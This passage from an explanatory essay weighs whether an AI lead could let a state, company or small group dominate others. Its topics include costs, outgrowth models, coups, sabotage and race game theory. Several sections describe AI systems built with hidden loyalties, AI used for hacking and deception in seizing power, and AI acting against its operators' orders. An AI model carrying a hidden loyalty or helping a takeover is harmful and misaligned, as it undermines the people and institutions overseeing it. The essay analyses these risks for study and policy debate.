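A tenfold saving looks ambitious on Pimpale's own figures. He examines two American space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 or 22 per cent on sales and administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching their products. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing, their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, making and launching would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale argues, however, that much of the price of components is the cost of designing and testing them. A satellite's star tracker, for example,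 can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

Even a tenfold saving on interceptors might not be enough. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side with missiles can overwhelm any shield by building more of them. A tenfold saving would only make the two cost the same. Pimpale reverses the advantage by cutting the interceptor's price to $100,000, a hundredfold saving. Instead of building more missiles, the side with missiles could also add decoys, which may cost much less.

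Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than threatened states adapt. Satellites and interceptors on the scale that Pimpale describes would be visible for years before they were ready. Rivals might not notice if a state suddenly got better at analysing the intelligence it already collects, and they would then have no reason to move their launchers. A software lead could therefore be more dangerous in the short run than an industrial one. But Winter-Levy expects that even if the technology changed overnight, a state would need time to test it and change its military plans.

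Both sides are arguing about systems that no one has built. The sceptics have the stronger case for the next few years, because the attacker must succeed almost everywhere at once and the defender has cheap countermeasures. Pimpale's argument becomes more persuasive if one country's AI stays far ahead for a decade, which is much longer than any lead developers have had so far.

### The American nuclear monopoly

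The United States was the only nuclear power from July 1945 to August 1949, yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union. In that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin. The United States did not use its bombs in response to the blockade, and supplied the city by air for almost a year.

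Winter-Levy gives political reasons for this. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

Another explanation is that the advantage was smaller than it looks. The United States had about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe. The monopoly ended before the stockpile reached the hundreds. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so leaders who wanted to wait for a larger stockpile had less time than they believed.

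The two explanations are hard to separate, because the stockpile would have grown faster if American leaders had planned to use it for conquest. If a shortage of bombs held the United States back, a country whose AI could multiply its factories in months might not face the same limit. If American leaders' reluctance was the reason, much depends on who controls the AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that an AI acting for itself might lack the human motives for holding back.

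### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, argues that this could happen if AI and robots did all the work. Output could then buy more machines, which would be more workers, and the growth rate would rise as the economy expanded. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

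Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. A country that follows the formula grows at the rate k·Y, so twice the output means twice the growth rate. In the table below, two countries start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and initially grow by 6 and 4 per cent a year.

| Year | Output of larger country | Output of smaller country | Larger country's share |
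|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Two months later, the formula gives the larger country infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. Davidson thinks the argument works only if output doubles at least every couple of years, and he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth nearly that much.

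Trade weakens the argument, because if countries share the benefits of growth by trading, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves, their bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

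But no country has all the machines, materials and skills it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to learn to make the chip-printing machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, recovery would take about 19 months. He thinks a government might accept that loss for lasting dominance, or avoid most of it by reducing trade gradually.

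He finds copying a more serious problem. American AI companies would want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A superintelligent American system might show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average. If other technologies spread as quickly and productivity doubled every year, the leader would be only 1.5 times as productive as a country seven months behind. It would be 128 times as productive if productivity doubled every month.

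To slow the copying, a government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a bloc of allies might do this to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group might do it after seizing power. Members of the bloc might fear that a majority would later do the same to the rest, but he doubts this fear would deter allies who share an ideology. He is unsure whether copying would keep the leader's share below 90 per cent.

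A country far ahead might also make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the sun's remaining energy, other countries could not catch up merely by learning its technology.

Davidson leaves out military responses, which could determine whether a country manages to outgrow its rivals. A nuclear power that expected to shrink to 1 per cent of world output could threaten war while it was still strong. Economic outgrowth therefore avoids the need for a disarming strike only if rivals let it happen. Outgrowth might also pay for such a strike later, because a country with nearly all the world's industry could afford the satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes.

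### A company against its own government

Davidson considers it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps gained by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to turn its AI's ideas into physical capital before another company caught up.

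The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company acquired $1 trillion of it and doubled its holdings every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. The initial $1 trillion is about four times what Anthropic has raised from investors since its founding. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible if the company first goes through an intelligence explosion in software.

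The company would also need months without interference from its government. A government can send inspectors, restrict exports, break up a monopoly or take over a data centre. Companies usually obey, as Anthropic did when it had to block foreign nationals from its best models. Governments can act quickly when they consider an industry vital. In April 1952 President Truman seized most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. But companies can also use the law to resist, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no authority to seize the mills.

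A company with a monopoly on frontier AI would have other ways to resist. Davidson expects it to lobby, fight in court and make the government depend on its services. If ministries and armed forces relied on the company's AI, switching it off might harm the government more than the company. Such dependence is much less likely while several companies sell similar models, because officials can change supplier.

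### Taking power from within

A small group might use AI to take over its own state rather than fight it. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this safeguard by doing these people's work. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the armed forces later bought. A few people with exclusive use of the best model could have it plan the takeover and break into government networks.

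*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that even a successful state project to build superintelligence could end American democracy. Supporters of an American race to superintelligence hope to defend democracy with a system that could overpower foreign armies, but whoever controlled that system would have a similar advantage over everyone else in the United States.

Such a takeover might need a much shorter lead than dominating other countries would, because coups often succeed or fail within days, while a few months is too short to outgrow the rest of the world. The conspirators would still need AI that could act in the physical world, or that soldiers and officials already relied on. At present, people carry the weapons and sign the orders, so hacking and deception are more plausible uses of AI than replacing an army. A group that captured one nuclear-armed state would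 still face the other nuclear-armed states.

Katzke and Futerman suggest AI systems should follow constitutional principles even when their operators order otherwise, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This could backfire if the AI misjudged what was legal, or if a developer secretly wrote the principles in its own favour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and making sure many parties keep access to frontier AI. This proposal relies less on the AI's judgement, but it would make it harder for a responsible leader to stay ahead.

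### Sabotage and deterrence

Rivals can act before a project has finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate them through AI. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and finally bomb data centres or their power supplies. Knowing this, no state would try to get far enough ahead to provoke an attack.

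The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important respect. A state retaliates against a nuclear attack after seeing it, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project produced a decisive system, and so would have to guess when that was about to happen. Attacking too early might start a war over an ordinary commercial model, while sabotage that came too late would achieve little. Pimpale expects sabotage to work only while the gap is small, since a leader far enough ahead will already have trained the AI that matters. The large American companies also use many data centres, so an attack on one centre might only delay them.

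Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that decisions about war depend on what leaders believe. A state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike was technically impossible. Mueller divides the ways to prevent such an attack into protecting AI projects, threatening retaliation and making peace more attractive. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to blame.

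Rapid progress could make misjudgements more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its speed, in which case the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Sarah Kreps, however, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states don't know how close their rivals are to AGI, so faster and more open development might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because haste leads developers to neglect safety and security. Commercial competition has sped up development, but companies' secrecy about their methods makes the openness Kreps describes harder to achieve.

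Frightened states might also change how they handle their own nuclear weapons. Horowitz argues that states are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as letting machines speed up escalation, when they doubt that their forces would survive an attack. So an AI lead could increase the risk of war before it gave the leader any usable advantage.

Several critics prefer defence to threats of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. States that could survive a period of being behind would have less reason to attack a leader.

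Weaker states can also form alliances. An alliance of every country except the United States would have about three quarters of world output, but those countries have received less than 30 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022. They have the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, the Taiwanese factories that use those machines, and most of the memory production. By withholding these, they could slow the leader more quickly than they could catch up with it, but many of them are American allies and might refuse.

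### When states would race and when they would hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for dangers such as war or loss of control over the AI.

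A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. If

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the gain, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80, or 16, so a cost of 18 would make restraint stable. Now suppose both countries come to believe that AGI gives its first owner a decisive advantage. The loser would be at the winner's mercy, so B falls almost to zero and the gain rises to about 20. This exceeds the cost of 18, so both would race.

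Katzke and Futerman argue that this belief should also raise the cost. An AI able to defeat any army would be disastrous if its developers lost control of it, and a rival that saw such an AI coming would have reason to attack. If the cost in the example rose from 18 to 30, restraint would be stable again. Katzke and Futerman also see a dilemma over secrecy, because rivals may keep up with the project if they can spy on it and may resort to force if they can't. The two analyses agree on the logic but disagree about whether a decisive advantage would raise the stakes of winning by more than it raised the dangers of racing.

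Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state wants to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In their illustration, both states get 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. So a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. If racing alone were worth 9, the required chance would rise to 50 per cent, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Their optimism therefore depends on racing alone being worth little, which supporters of a race deny.

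Another of their examples shows why restraint needs inspection. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance of an equally bad outcome, China building it, if it holds back. The United States will then build it. If inspectors could reduce the chance of secret Chinese development to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back.

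Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that benefit from ordinary AI progress while they wait for AGI. Suppose the gain from accelerating alone is 16 and the cost is 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, restraint is stable if its yearly benefits exceed those of accelerating alone by at least 0.7. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 6. In this case, an agreement is easier to keep while AGI still seems far away. However, the model assumes that both countries have the same information and the same payoffs, and the United States and China differ in both.

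Researchers also disagree about whether inspectors could verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. The present race supports their view, because the most capable systems are commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance with special hardware. That might help with weapons, but it would not limit a company's research on its next commercial model.

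The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. After Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. An incident channel could help prevent a war caused by a misunderstanding, but it would not reveal whether either government was secretly accelerating its AI development.
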